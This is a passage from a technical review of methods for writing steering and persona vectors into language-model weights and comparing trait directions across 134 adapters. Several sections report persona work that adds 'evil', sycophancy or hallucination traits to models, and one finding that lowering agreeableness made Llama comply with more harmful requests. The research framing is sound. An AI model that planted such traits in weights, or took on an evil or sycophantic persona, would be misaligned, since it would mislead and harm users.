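If the aim is to store a steering vector in the weights, there is no reason to restrict the teacher to numbers. *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* describes how to do this for an "evil" persona vector in Qwen2.5 7B. The steered teacher answers questions that are likely to bring out the trait, and the student learns to match its probabilities by minimising

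$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{steered}} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}\big) = \sum_y P_{\text{steered}}(y)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{steered}}(y)}{P_{\text{student}}(y)}$$

at each token of the answer, where $y$ runs over the vocabulary. The student therefore learns from the probabilities of all possible tokens, and not just from the one the teacher happened to write. The post adds the vector only while the model writes its answer, which an output bias can't reproduce, but an adapter might learn to tell the answer from the prompt. The post reports that the students recovered most of the steering effect. However, many of its scores are runs of consecutive digits, such as 56.789 and 67.890, and don't look like real measurements.

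Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, use the same idea to improve reasoning. They had each model attempt 512 maths problems four times. They then took a difference in means between attempts that reached the right answer within a set number of tokens and all the others, after scaling every activation to length 1. With $d$ for the resulting direction, also of length 1, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model with

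$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,d$$

at one layer. During training, the student writes its own solution, and at each token it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher would assign there. This lets the teacher correct the student in situations that the student actually gets into. After training, the student runs without steering.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four sets of competition problems. In the third column, the teacher was an unsteered copy of the model with a reference solution in its prompt. The fourth column shows results for reinforcement learning from correct and incorrect answers.

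| Model | Original | Teacher with solution | Reinforcement learning | Steered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 64.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.3 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62.3 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.3 |

The steered teacher gave the best average for every model, but it beat the best alternative that Lu and colleagues tested by only 0.1 to 1.6 points. The first model solved 70.9% of programming problems at least once in 12 attempts, up from 65.7%.

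The gains depend on the direction. Accuracy fell as training went on when the original direction was shuffled, reversed or replaced with a random one. But we can't tell from accuracy whether the student's activations moved along $d$ or whether its weights produce similar answers in another way.

The fixed vector also taught the student different things at different points in a solution. Where the student assessed its own uncertainty, the teacher's probabilities trained it to use words like "probably" less and "wait" more. In final answers, they trained it to use "therefore" more.

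Several directions worked about equally well. On one set of hard problems, Lu and colleagues trained the first model in the table twice, once with a direction from the original problems and once with a direction from the hard problems. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.71, but the resulting students scored 70.1% and 71.0%. A direction from just 16 problems, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the original, gave a student that scored 70.8%.

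## Writing a steering vector directly into the weights

One can calculate a weight edit directly from a steering vector instead of distilling the vector into the model by gradient descent. The projection edit does this for removing or scaling a direction, but in its basic form it changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream by the same proportion. Newer methods set how much to change each part of the model and which inputs the edit should affect.

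Most current models have no bias term that could hold a constant vector, so these methods mainly use rank-1 updates, $\Delta W = \lambda\,ba^\top$. The steering vector sets the output direction $b$, but the input direction $a$ can be chosen in more than one sensible way.

### How Steer2Edit builds an edit

Each attention block runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, and each MLP has thousands of hidden units, called neurons. *Steer2Edit* edits heads and neurons one at a time. The matrix $W$ is a head's share of the attention block's output matrix, or a neuron's column of the MLP's last matrix. The method first computes a difference in means, $v$, at the output of every attention block and every MLP, and each head or neuron uses the $v$ from its own attention block or MLP. The edit takes three steps, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1.

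1. **Output direction.** The edit writes along $\hat v$. This is the only choice that leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.
2. **Input direction.** For an input $h$, the component already contributes $\hat v^\top W h$ along the trait direction. The edit should be strong where this contribution is strong, so its input direction is $\hat k = W^\top \hat v / \|W^\top \hat v\|$.
3. **Strength.** With $\mu$ for the component's average input, let $g = \cos(v, W\mu)$, which measures how well its average output lines up with the trait. The strength is then

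$$\lambda = \text{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

The researcher sets $\rho$ and $\alpha$. Any component with $|g|$ below $\rho\alpha$ gets no edit, and this is how the method selects components.

For example, let $v = (1, 0)$, $\mu = (1, 0)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $\hat k = (0.6, 0.8)$, the average output is $(3, 4)$ and $g = 0.6$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the strength is $(0.6 - 0.1)/0.4 = 1.25$, and

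$$\Delta W = 1.25\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row, which writes along $v$, grows by 25%, from $(3, 4)$ to $(3.75, 5)$, and the bottom row stays the same. A component with $g = -0.3$ would get a strength of −0.5, and one with $g = 0.05$ would get no edit.

As the example suggests, this is the same projection edit. Substituting $\hat k$ gives $\Delta W = (\lambda/\|W^\top\hat v\|)\,\hat v\hat v^\top W$, which scales each component's contribution along $v$ by a factor specific to that component. Components that on average write towards the trait do so more strongly, and those that write against it do so less strongly.

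The method involves no training, but it needs a search for good values of $\alpha$ and $\rho$, with $\rho$ set separately for attention and the MLPs. *Steer2Edit* first tries 125 combinations, discards those that make the model produce nonsense on 20 simple prompts, and then searches a finer grid around the promising ones. The search takes minutes per model.

The experiments had three goals, each tested in two models: resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), answering truthfully and reasoning more briefly. At equal accuracy on unrelated tasks, the edits beat the best activation steering by 17.2%, 9.8% and 12.2% on average. In Llama 3 8B, the edits raised the share of questions on which the model preferred the truthful answer from 40.3% to 53.1%, but lowered average accuracy on unrelated tasks from 65.8% to 62.7%. In Llama 2 70B, they raised the refusal rate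 under jailbreaks from 66.6% to 97.0%, but lowered accuracy on unrelated tasks from 51.8% to 35.7%.

One of the paper's ablations makes the weight edit act more like a constant vector by replacing $\hat k$ with the average input $\mu$, so that the edit responds to what inputs have in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the three target behaviours hardly changed (0.76 instead of 0.79), but average accuracy on other tasks fell from 0.54 to 0.41. So letting the edit's strength follow the component's existing behaviour seems to protect the model's other abilities. Restricting the edit to a few components also matters, because accuracy fell to 0.22 with $\alpha = 0$, which edits all of them.

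### Training-free task vectors

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, want edits that can be added, subtracted and combined like ordinary task vectors. They start from vectors extracted with the persona-vector pipeline and choose the input direction using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

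$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,p_i q_i^\top$$

Each piece has an input direction $q_i$, an output direction $p_i$ and a size $\sigma_i$. The edit keeps the input directions and sizes but makes every piece write along the steering vector:

$$\Delta W = \hat v\left(\sum_i \text{sign}(\mu^\top q_i)\,\sigma_i q_i\right)^\top, \qquad W \leftarrow W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

The signs ensure that no piece pushes the average input $\mu$ away from the trait. On that input, the edit adds $\alpha\sum_i\sigma_i|\mu^\top q_i|$ times $\hat v$. Because $\Delta W$ and $W$ have the same sum of squared entries, $\alpha$ is the size of the edit relative to the matrix. Perin and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 0.03 and 0.05 in their main experiments.

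Suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, $\mu = (1, -2)$ and $\hat v = (0, 1)$. The input direction is then $(3, -1)$. Before multiplying by $\alpha$, the edit adds $5\hat v$ for the average input $\mu$, nothing for $(1, 3)$ and $-4\hat v$ for $(-1, 1)$. The edit pushes towards the trait on average, but may not do so for a particular input.

This method can make a component write along $v$ even if it never did before, whereas Steer2Edit only scales what a component already writes.

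Perin and colleagues compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with a judge scoring each trait from 0 to 100. They applied their own edit to the attention output matrices of 6 to 17 neighbouring layers. They tested adding a trait on ordinary questions, where the original models scored between 0 and 17. They tested suppressing it with system prompts instructing the models to show the trait, under which the original models scored between 65 and 98.

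| Model and trait | Adding: Steer2Edit | Adding: training-free task vector | Suppressing: Steer2Edit | Suppressing: training-free task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 26.7 | 63.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama, hallucination | 89.3 | 98.6 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 81.4 | 94.6 | 5.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 5.0 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 94.2 | 99.8 | 34.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 50.4 | 89.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

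Training-free task vectors were better than Steer2Edit at adding traits in all six cases, with the largest gaps for evil. The original models scored zero for evil, so Steer2Edit may have had little to amplify. Each method was better at suppressing traits in three cases.

The clearest difference is in general knowledge. Adding a trait with Steer2Edit lowered MMLU scores by 4.3 to 8.4 points, while the new method lowered them by at most 1.1. The results for school maths are more mixed. With hallucination added, both models scored about 76% on GSM8K with Steer2Edit, compared with 73–74% with the new method.

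MMLU also doesn't measure loss of coherence. Perin and colleagues chose the setting with the highest trait score among those with a coherence of at least 70 out of 100, and their edits for the evil trait barely met that threshold, at 70.6 and 70.9. For hallucination in Llama, coherence was 73.9 with their edit and 86.6 with Steer2Edit, so part of the gain in trait strength came with less coherent text.

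The comparison may also understate what Steer2Edit can do. Perin and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and the Steer2Edit settings they report all lie on the coarse grid, without the finer search that *Steer2Edit* recommends. To suppress traits, they reversed the sign of the edits they had tuned for adding them. In Qwen, the reversed hallucination edit cut the MMLU score from 71.8% to 24.1% and coherence to almost zero, so the 34.3 in the table comes from a broken model. Tuning the suppression edit separately might have avoided this.

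Perin and colleagues also compared their edit with ordinary steering at the same layer of Llama, over a range of strengths. Their edit produced more of the trait for the same drop in MMLU score. They attribute this to encoding the change in the weights. But an activation edit that added the same amounts at the same tokens would have the same effect, so the advantage must come from how the strength varies with the input or from which tokens the edit affects.

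The edits combine well. Subtracting all three from Llama brought every trait below 2 and left MMLU at 68.4%, whereas the three Steer2Edit edits together reduced MMLU to 39.3%. This is partly because the edits also affect traits other than the ones they are named for. In Qwen, subtracting the hallucination edit alone reduced evil from 69.9 to 0.02 and sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6, which left little for the other two edits to reduce.

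For sycophancy, the size of the effect also depends heavily on the test. Subtracting the edit from Llama lowered the judge's sycophancy score from 92.1 to 14.6. On an older set of questions that test whether the model agrees with a user's stated views, it lowered sycophancy only from 95.3% to 92.1% on language research, from 91.2% to 88.2% on philosophy and from 83.5% to 75.3% on politics.

### Edits with more than one direction

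Rank-1 edits vary only the strength of the push. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, let the direction vary as well. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads an activation $x$ and scores how strongly a concept is present:

$$f(x) = x^\top A x + w^\top x + b$$

They then steer in the direction that raises the score fastest:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha(2Ax + w)$$

If $A = 0$, this is ordinary steering with the fixed vector $w$. Otherwise, the shift depends on the current activation. For a one-dimensional activation $x$ and $f(x) = -(x-3)^2$, steering at $\alpha = 0.25$ turns $x$ into $0.5x + 1.5$. This moves 0 to 1.5 and 5 to 4, and leaves 3 unchanged, whereas a fixed vector would move all three by the same amount.

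The new activation is a matrix times $x$ plus a constant, so a researcher can fold the whole operation into the layer that produces $x$. If that layer has weights $W$ and bias $c$, the new ones are

$$W' = (I + 2\alpha A)W, \qquad c' = (I + 2\alpha A)c + \alpha w$$

Zhu and Khalili prove that this method works only for probes that are at most quadratic. Any other probe has to be evaluated while the model runs. The constant $\alpha w$ still needs a bias term, as any fixed vector does. The method can't fold steering of the residual stream into existing weights, because the stream passes from layer to layer without going through a matrix. It is therefore better suited to steering the output of a single attention head than to applying a persona vector.

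On multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, the best quadratic version lowered the tendency to choose the sycophantic letter by 0.078, compared with 0.040 for contrastive activation addition. The largest increase was 0.033, compared with 0.007. (The scale is based on the probabilities of the two letters, so all of these changes are small.)

A separate test on Llama 2 7B shows that the benefit comes from the varying direction. When Zhu and Khalili replaced that direction with its average over the training activations, a combined score for truthful and informative answers fell from 20.4 to 13.5. A plain difference in means scored 18.8.

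One can also skip the steering vector and start from a prompt. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, run a model on the same text with and without an instruction. At each token $i$ they record $a_i$, the attention output without the instruction, and $\delta_i$, the shift that the instruction causes. The average of the $\delta_i$ is a vector much like the prompt shift. They also look for one change $M$ to the MLP's first matrix $W$ that reproduces the shift at every token as closely as possible:

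$$\min_M \sum_i \|Ma_i - W\delta_i\|^2$$

*Learning without training* gave exact rank-1 solutions for a single input. Least squares finds the update that best fits many inputs, and this update can have a high rank. The procedure patches the layers in order and reruns the partly patched model before each new patch, so each patch accounts for the earlier ones.

With ten examples, the patches made Gemma 3 1B add or multiply three digits without being told to, and it was 100% accurate, the same as with the instruction. For naming capitals and countries, accuracy was 47.6% with the patch and 79.0% with the instruction.

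Mazzawi and colleagues also stored made-up dictionaries in the weights, which a single steering vector would be unlikely to do. For a dictionary with 32 entries, the patched model gave the right value 91% of the time when questions used the same wording as those used to create the patch, but only 42.7% of the time when the wording was different. The patch had apparently fitted the activations that particular phrasings produce, so good results on the original prompts are weak evidence that a patch will work on new ones.

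### Further training after the edit

Later training can change an edit to the weights, unlike an activation edit, which stays as the researcher left it. To test whether weight edits last, Glass and colleagues embedded projection edits in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data.

One of their edits makes answers shorter. They computed the difference in means between prompts with and without a request for a very brief answer, and strengthened that direction by amounts that varied across layers. They measured answer length on 300 prompts such as "Explain the stock market", each followed by the same request. The edit therefore makes the models respond more strongly to an instruction they already follow.

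The edit reduced the mean length from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens, and after supervised training it was 68.6. To express how much of the effect survives, Glass and colleagues define behavioural preservation as

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{ft}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{edit}}}$$

where the three lengths are those of the original model, the further-trained model and the edited model. A value of 1 means that the whole effect remains, and 0 means that the model has gone back to its original length. The mean lengths give $39.2/47.1 = 0.83$, but averaging the five models' own values gives 0.73, and neither figure describes a typical model.

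| Model | Original length | After the edit | After supervised training | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 |

The three Llama models stayed as brief as the edit had made them or became briefer. SOLAR returned to its original answer length. Qwen recovered most of its original length, but its answers were so short that this was a change of ten tokens. Glass and colleagues don't report how the same supervised training changes answer length in unedited models, so the training itself could have caused some of the extra brevity in the Llama models.

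The obvious explanation for SOLAR is that training undid the edit. Glass and colleagues test this with the vector recovery ratio. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the row $d^\top W$ describes how a matrix writes along $d$, and its length measures how strongly it can do so. The ratio compares that length in the original, edited and further-trained weights:

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^\top W_{\text{ft}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{edit}}\|}{\|d^\top W_{\text{orig}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{edit}}\|}$$

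This $\rho$ is unrelated to the setting in Steer2Edit. If an edit raises the length from 10 to 15 and training lowers it to 14.9, the ratio is $-0.1/-5 = 0.02$, so training has undone 2% of the edit. A ratio of 1 would mean the matrix writes along $d$ as strongly as it did originally.

For the brevity edits, the ratio after supervised training averaged 0.0004 and never exceeded 0.001. Training returned SOLAR's answers to full length while undoing at most 0.1% of the edit. Supervised training also largely restored a different behaviour that Glass and colleagues had suppressed. Across all 20 runs in the study, training reversed an average of only 0.4% of the weight edit.

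Training can change what a matrix writes along $d$ and still leave the ratio near zero. Suppose $d^\top W$ is $(10, 0)$ originally and $(15, 0)$ after the edit, and training then adds $(0, 1)$. The length is now 15.03, so the ratio is close to zero, but the matrix's output along $d$ now also depends on a second input. Something like this happened in the experiments. Over all runs, training changed the matrices 2.9 times as much along $d$ as along random directions, but the changes hardly overlapped with the edit. Measured directly, they cancelled 0.09% of the edit on average and never more than 0.79%.

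Training therefore restored the behaviour in some other way, which Glass and colleagues didn't trace. They measured only the output matrices of attention and the MLPs. Training could have changed the matrices that read the residual stream, or the inputs to the edited matrices, as in the example above. In either case, the behaviour can change even if the edit stays intact, because the behaviour also depends on the rest of the network.

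Glass and colleagues think an edit's effect fades more when the training data contradict it. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the amount of contradicting data, and SOLAR's answers returned to full length even though they say few training examples directly contradicted brevity.

Glass and colleagues also trained the edited models by reinforcement learning, after which the mean length was 59.4 tokens and preservation averaged 1.03. The same training reduced the mean length only to 95.9 tokens in unedited models, so most of the brevity came from the edit. These results don't show that reinforcement learning preserves edits better than supervised training does, because the two kinds of run used different data, and the supervised runs had ten times the learning rate and more than twice as many steps. Glass and colleagues also warn against comparing the two as methods.

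They suspect that once a behaviour has returned in this way, the original direction no longer controls it. Steering the retrained models along that direction again would test this, but they haven't done so. For now, they recommend testing the behaviour itself after any further training. Checking SOLAR's weights for the edit would not have revealed that its answers were long again.

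## Comparing activation directions and weight directions across many traits

Most of the comparisons so far involve one trait, or a few traits one at a time. With a hundred traits, one can also compare how the traits relate to each other, such as whether "kind" is close to "warm" and far from "cold" among both the weight updates and the activations.

### Direction, size and arrangement

Two shifts in the residual stream can agree in direction, which cosine similarity measures, and in size, which the ratio of their lengths measures. Neither implies the other. If $p$ is the prompt shift for a trait and $a$ is the fine-tuning shift, the share of the prompt shift that the fine-tune delivers depends on both:

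$$\frac{a\cdot p}{\|p\|^2} = \frac{\|a\|}{\|p\|}\cos(a,p)$$

If a fine-tune moves the activations as far as the prompt does, and the cosine between the two shifts is 0.6, the fine-tune's shift along the prompt's direction is 60% as large as the prompt's shift.

A shift and a weight update have different numbers of entries, so these measures can't compare them. But one can compute the cosine for every pair of traits within each space, then check whether the two lists of cosines agree. Here is an invented example.

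| Pair of traits | Cosine between activation shifts | Cosine between weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and warm | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Kind and tidy | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Warm and tidy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.998, so the traits have almost the same arrangement in both spaces, although every cosine differs between them. The 134 traits form 8,911 pairs, which aren't independent because each trait appears in 133 of them, so the usual significance test would overstate the significance of the correlation. A better test is to shuffle the trait names in one space many times and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the original.

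The pattern of similarities among traits can be informative even when comparing two sets of weight updates. In September 2026 the persona-curvature project trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 134 personality traits in Qwen3.5-4B. The AI model Claude compiled the persona-curvature wiki (2026) from the project's files. According to the wiki's *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)*, the team retrained 40 of the traits on the same data from a different random starting point. The old and new updates for the same trait had a cosine of only 0.018, which alone would suggest they were unrelated. Yet each of the 40 new updates was closer to the original for its own trait than to any of the other 133, and the pairwise cosines among the new updates correlated with those among the originals at 0.997.

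The low cosine comes from the matrix $A$ in LoRA's update, $\Delta W = BA$. $A$ starts out random, and the wiki's *Weight-space geometry* reports that it moved by only 1.5% of its length during training, so it acts as a nearly fixed filter. If unrestricted training would push the weights along $G$, LoRA gives something close to $GA^\top A$, which keeps only the part of $G$ that reads from 64 random directions in the model's 2,560-dimensional residual stream. Two such filters overlap by about $64/2560 = 0.025$, so two runs with different filters have a cosine of about that size even if $G$ is the same. Two traits trained with the same filter have roughly the cosine that their unrestricted updates would have. A cosine near zero between two LoRA adapters is therefore weak evidence about whether they do the same thing, unless they started from the same $A$.

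### What all the traits share

Suppose that prompts for four traits shift the activations as follows: kind $(10, 1, 0)$, cold $(10, -1, 0)$, tidy $(10, 0, 1)$ and messy $(10, 0, -1)$. Every pair has a cosine of at least 0.98, opposites included, because the first coordinate dominates. Centring subtracts the mean over all $n$ traits from each shift:

$$\tilde a_t = a_t - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} a_s$$

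The mean here is $(10, 0, 0)$. After centring, kind and cold have a cosine of −1, and kind and tidy have a cosine of 0.

Real shifts have the same problem. In the persona-curvature data, the cosine between the prompt shifts for any two traits was around 0.8. Without centring, a comparison mostly measures whether the model's character has changed, rather than which character it now has.

For weight updates, one can centre the table of inner products without ever writing out the billions of entries. The inner product of two LoRA updates needs only small matrices,

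$$\langle B_iA_i,\ B_jA_j\rangle = \sum_{k,l}\big(B_i^\top B_j\big)_{kl}\big(A_iA_j^\top\big)_{kl}$$

which are 64 by 64 for these adapters. One adds this up over all the adapted matrices, then subtracts each trait's average from its row and column and adds back the overall average.

One risk of centring is that the part it removes depends on which traits are in the set. With only two traits, the centred vectors have a cosine of −1 whatever the traits are. Another risk is that the shared part it removes can itself affect the model's behaviour. Adding the average of the 134 updates to the original model made it stop offering advice and start speaking in the first person, as a character with feelings.

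One also needs a noise floor, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. The team computed each adapter's activation shift separately on two halves of its questions, and the median cosine between the halves was 0.96. Having too few questions therefore can't explain a cosine well below that between a prompt shift and a fine-tuning shift. For weight updates, the comparison depends on what one repeats. Training the same trait from a new random starting point gives the cosine of 0.018 mentioned above, which is still clearly higher than the cosine of about 0.001 that the wiki's *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* gives for different traits.

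### Trait directions in weight space

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, made task vectors for the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 dialogues for the high end of each dimension and another 10,000 for the low end. To test the models, they turned a 44-item personality questionnaire into an interview and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5.

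Scaling a single vector gives good control over its trait. In Llama, the correlation between a vector's strength and the score for its trait was above 0.9, and agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. Strengths above 1 exaggerated the trait beyond what fine-tuning had produced. The vectors also worked in other models built on Llama 3.1 8B. For example, a model trained to play Beethoven scored 2.4 for extraversion, and 3.9 after Sun and colleagues added the high-extraversion vector.

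Using five vectors at once gave much less control, with an average correlation of 0.58. Sun and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the vectors, since they found cosine similarities above 0.3 across the whole set of ten. They also tested single vectors at strengths up to 2 but kept each of the five between 0.1 and 0.4, because instruction-following suffered when the strengths added up to more than 2. This narrower range may account for some of the drop, since it would lower the correlation even if the vectors didn't interfere. Dropping a random half of each vector's entries and doubling the rest, a method called DaRE, raised the correlation to 0.65. Describing the five traits in a prompt gave 0.83.

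The overlap is clearest when one subtracts a vector. Subtracting the low-extraversion vector, for example, should make a model more extraverted. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting low-trait vectors did raise the scores, but their numbers for Llama show the opposite.

| Trait | Original model | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
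| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

All ten scores fell, and they fell further when the high-trait vector was subtracted, so the vectors do contain something specific to the trait. But if the high vector is $c + d$ and the low vector is $c - d$, subtracting either one also subtracts the shared part $c$. This shared part seems to include the habit of talking like a person with a personality, because the models began to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. The difference between the two vectors, $2d$, would be a cleaner direction to steer along.

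Sun and colleagues also compared the activations of fine-tuned models with those of the original model under a personality prompt. The cosine between them was above 0.90 at every layer, which they read as strong alignment. But this doesn't show that prompting and fine-tuning move the model the same way, because they compared whole activations and not shifts. In the four-trait example, if the original activation is zero except for a 10 in the first coordinate and the traits change only the other two, the "kind" and "cold" activations have a cosine of 0.98 even though their shifts point in opposite directions.

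The overlap between opposite traits seems to depend on the training data. *Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters that amplify or suppress each of the Big Five personality traits in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Training begins with preference pairs in which a teacher model writes both answers, so each pair contrasts two characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, every amplifier had a negative cosine similarity with the suppressor of the same trait. Sun and colleagues trained their models only to imitate examples, so nothing in the training pushed the two ends of a trait apart.

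The persona-curvature adapters support this explanation. After preference training, the weight updates for adjectives from the same end of a Big Five dimension had an average cosine of 0.24, and those for adjectives from opposite ends had −0.08. In a second stage, the team fine-tuned the model on transcripts it had written in character. The updates from that stage had a positive cosine even for opposite adjectives, 0.12.

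Baines and colleagues found that each adapter moved its trait largely in step with its scale, and that adding two adapters gave roughly the sum of their effects. In Llama, every adapter changed its own trait more than the other four. The effects reached behaviour that personality questionnaires don't cover:

- Multiplying the neuroticism amplifier by −1 made Gemma 3 27B less frustrated by impossible puzzles, much as the neuroticism suppressor did.
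- Lower agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests.
- Amplifying agreeableness and conscientiousness together reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks, with little increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

With five adapters combined, Llama's general knowledge usually began to decline once their scales added up to more than about 2, close to the limit Sun and colleagues had found for instruction-following.

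These adapters' updates also share a component. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter from a description that asked for no change in any of the five traits. It changed how often Llama wrongly apologised after a user's objection by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. They also found a direction in weight space that separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters. They shifted the adapters along this direction to get cleaner traits, but the adapters lost their traits instead. Centring is therefore the right way to compare updates, but a model may still need the shared component to show a trait.

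### 134 traits in one model

The persona-curvature study used 100 adjectives that psychologists use as markers of the Big Five and 34 from a wider list. For each trait, a teacher model wrote a 120- to 200-word description, called a "constitution", and used it to write preference pairs in which the rejected answer came from a character with the opposite trait. The 134 adapters, one for each trait, were trained on the same 445 prompts from the same random starting point.

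The wiki's *What the adapters do to activations* compares each adapter with its constitution used as a system prompt. The model answered 64 questions with only the constitution, and again with only the adapter. The team averaged the layer-16 activations over up to 96 tokens of each answer and subtracted the plain model's averages. They did the same for the tokens of the user's question, which are identical in every condition.

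| Measure | Answer tokens | User's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Size: fine-tuning shift divided by prompt shift (median) | 1.01 | 0.26 |
| Direction: cosine between the two shifts, same trait | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Direction: cosine between the two shifts, different traits | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Arrangement: fine-tuning shifts and weight updates | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| Arrangement: fine-tuning shifts and prompt shifts | 0.781 | 0.415 |

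(The arrangement figures use centred vectors, and the cosines don't.)

Measured on the answers, training a trait shifts the activations as far as prompting it does, and in a related direction. The cosine between the two shifts is 0.60. The baseline is 0.34 rather than zero because any adapter and any constitution shift the activations in partly the same direction. For 43 of the 134 traits, the adapter's shift was closer to its own constitution's shift than to any other constitution's, compared with one expected by chance. At layer 24, this was true of 68 traits.

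Much of an adapter's effect outside its own prompt's direction still lies along the directions of other prompts' shifts. The five main directions of the prompt shifts accounted for 41% of the variation among the fine-tuning shifts, and the 40 main directions accounted for 64%, compared with 1.5% for a random set of 40 directions.

The fine-tuning shifts follow the weight updates ($r = 0.865$) more closely than the prompt shifts (0.781). This is expected, because the updates cause the fine-tuning shifts, including any quirks of training. More surprisingly, the prompt shifts, which involve no training, are also arranged much like the weight updates (0.737). Centring only the activations gives a correlation of 0.705, which none of 2,000 shuffles of the trait names matched.

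The activation and weight directions agree partly because both start from the same constitutions. Similar constitutions make similar system prompts and lead the teacher to write similar training data. Two control experiments show that the arrangement of the weight updates depends on this data. The arrangement lost its structure when the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs. When they instead gave each trait name another trait's data, the structure remained but matched the data rather than the names. The team says independently written constitutions would be a stronger test. New questions would be too, because the 64 questions used came from the training prompts.

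The wiki's *Activation-space analyses* lists further limits. Everything comes from one model and one training recipe, and all the adapters compared with prompts share a single random starting point. The correlation also varies by layer. It was 0.705 at layer 16, which the team chose in advance, and 0.775 at layer 19. The adapters delivered a median of 62% of the prompt shift, but that figure only compares vectors. Nobody judged the models' behaviour in these runs, so it doesn't show how kind or anxious the answers were.

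In separate tests, the team added combinations of the updates to the model and had another model judge the answers. At the strength of one adapter, a direction for warmth raised the judged trait by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and reversing the direction lowered it by 2.1. Mixtures were less predictable. When the team predicted the effects of ten combinations of Big Five directions by adding the separate effects, the typical error was 53% of the prediction, 2.5 times what noise in the judge would explain. Baines and colleagues' "approximately additive" finding may therefore not carry over to other models and mixtures. On its companion site, *Personality in weight space*, the team says its claims about behaviour are its weakest.

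### A trained trait and a prompted trait together

The wiki's *Adapter x constitution, 16 x 16* found that an adapter and a prompt together moved the activations further than either did alone, but less than the sum of their separate shifts. The team ran each of 16 adapters under 16 constitutions. They centred the shifts and measured them along the prompt's direction for the trait, in units of the prompt's own shift. The prompt alone therefore scores 1.00. The adapter alone scored 0.70, and the two together scored 1.18, compared with 1.70 if the shifts had simply added.

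In 22 of the 256 combinations, the adapter and the constitution came from opposite ends of the same Big Five dimension. In the first analysis, which used uncentred shifts, the combined model was closer to the prompt's character in 16 of the 22, which suggested that a system prompt usually overrides training. After centring, the count fell to 8, and the team withdrew the claim. On average, the combined shift went about half the usual distance towards each character (0.50 towards the prompt's and 0.52 towards the adapter's), but pairs varied widely. A prompt to be organised overrode the "disorganised" adapter, while a prompt to be relaxed had little effect on the "anxious" adapter.

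On the user's tokens, the effects of the adapter and the prompt were nearly additive. For pairs from different dimensions, the best fit used 0.96 of the adapter's shift and 0.92 of the prompt's, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 on the answers. One possible explanation is that adapters barely change the activations on the user's tokens, and the first-order approximation works best for small changes. Another is that an answer can express only so much of a trait. If the prompt alone makes an answer about a spreadsheet nearly as kind as it can be, an adapter can't add much.

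### The text confound

A model with a new trait writes different answers from the original model, and different text produces different activations in any model. So when researchers average activations over each model's own answers, part of the shift would appear even if they ran both sets of answers through the original model.

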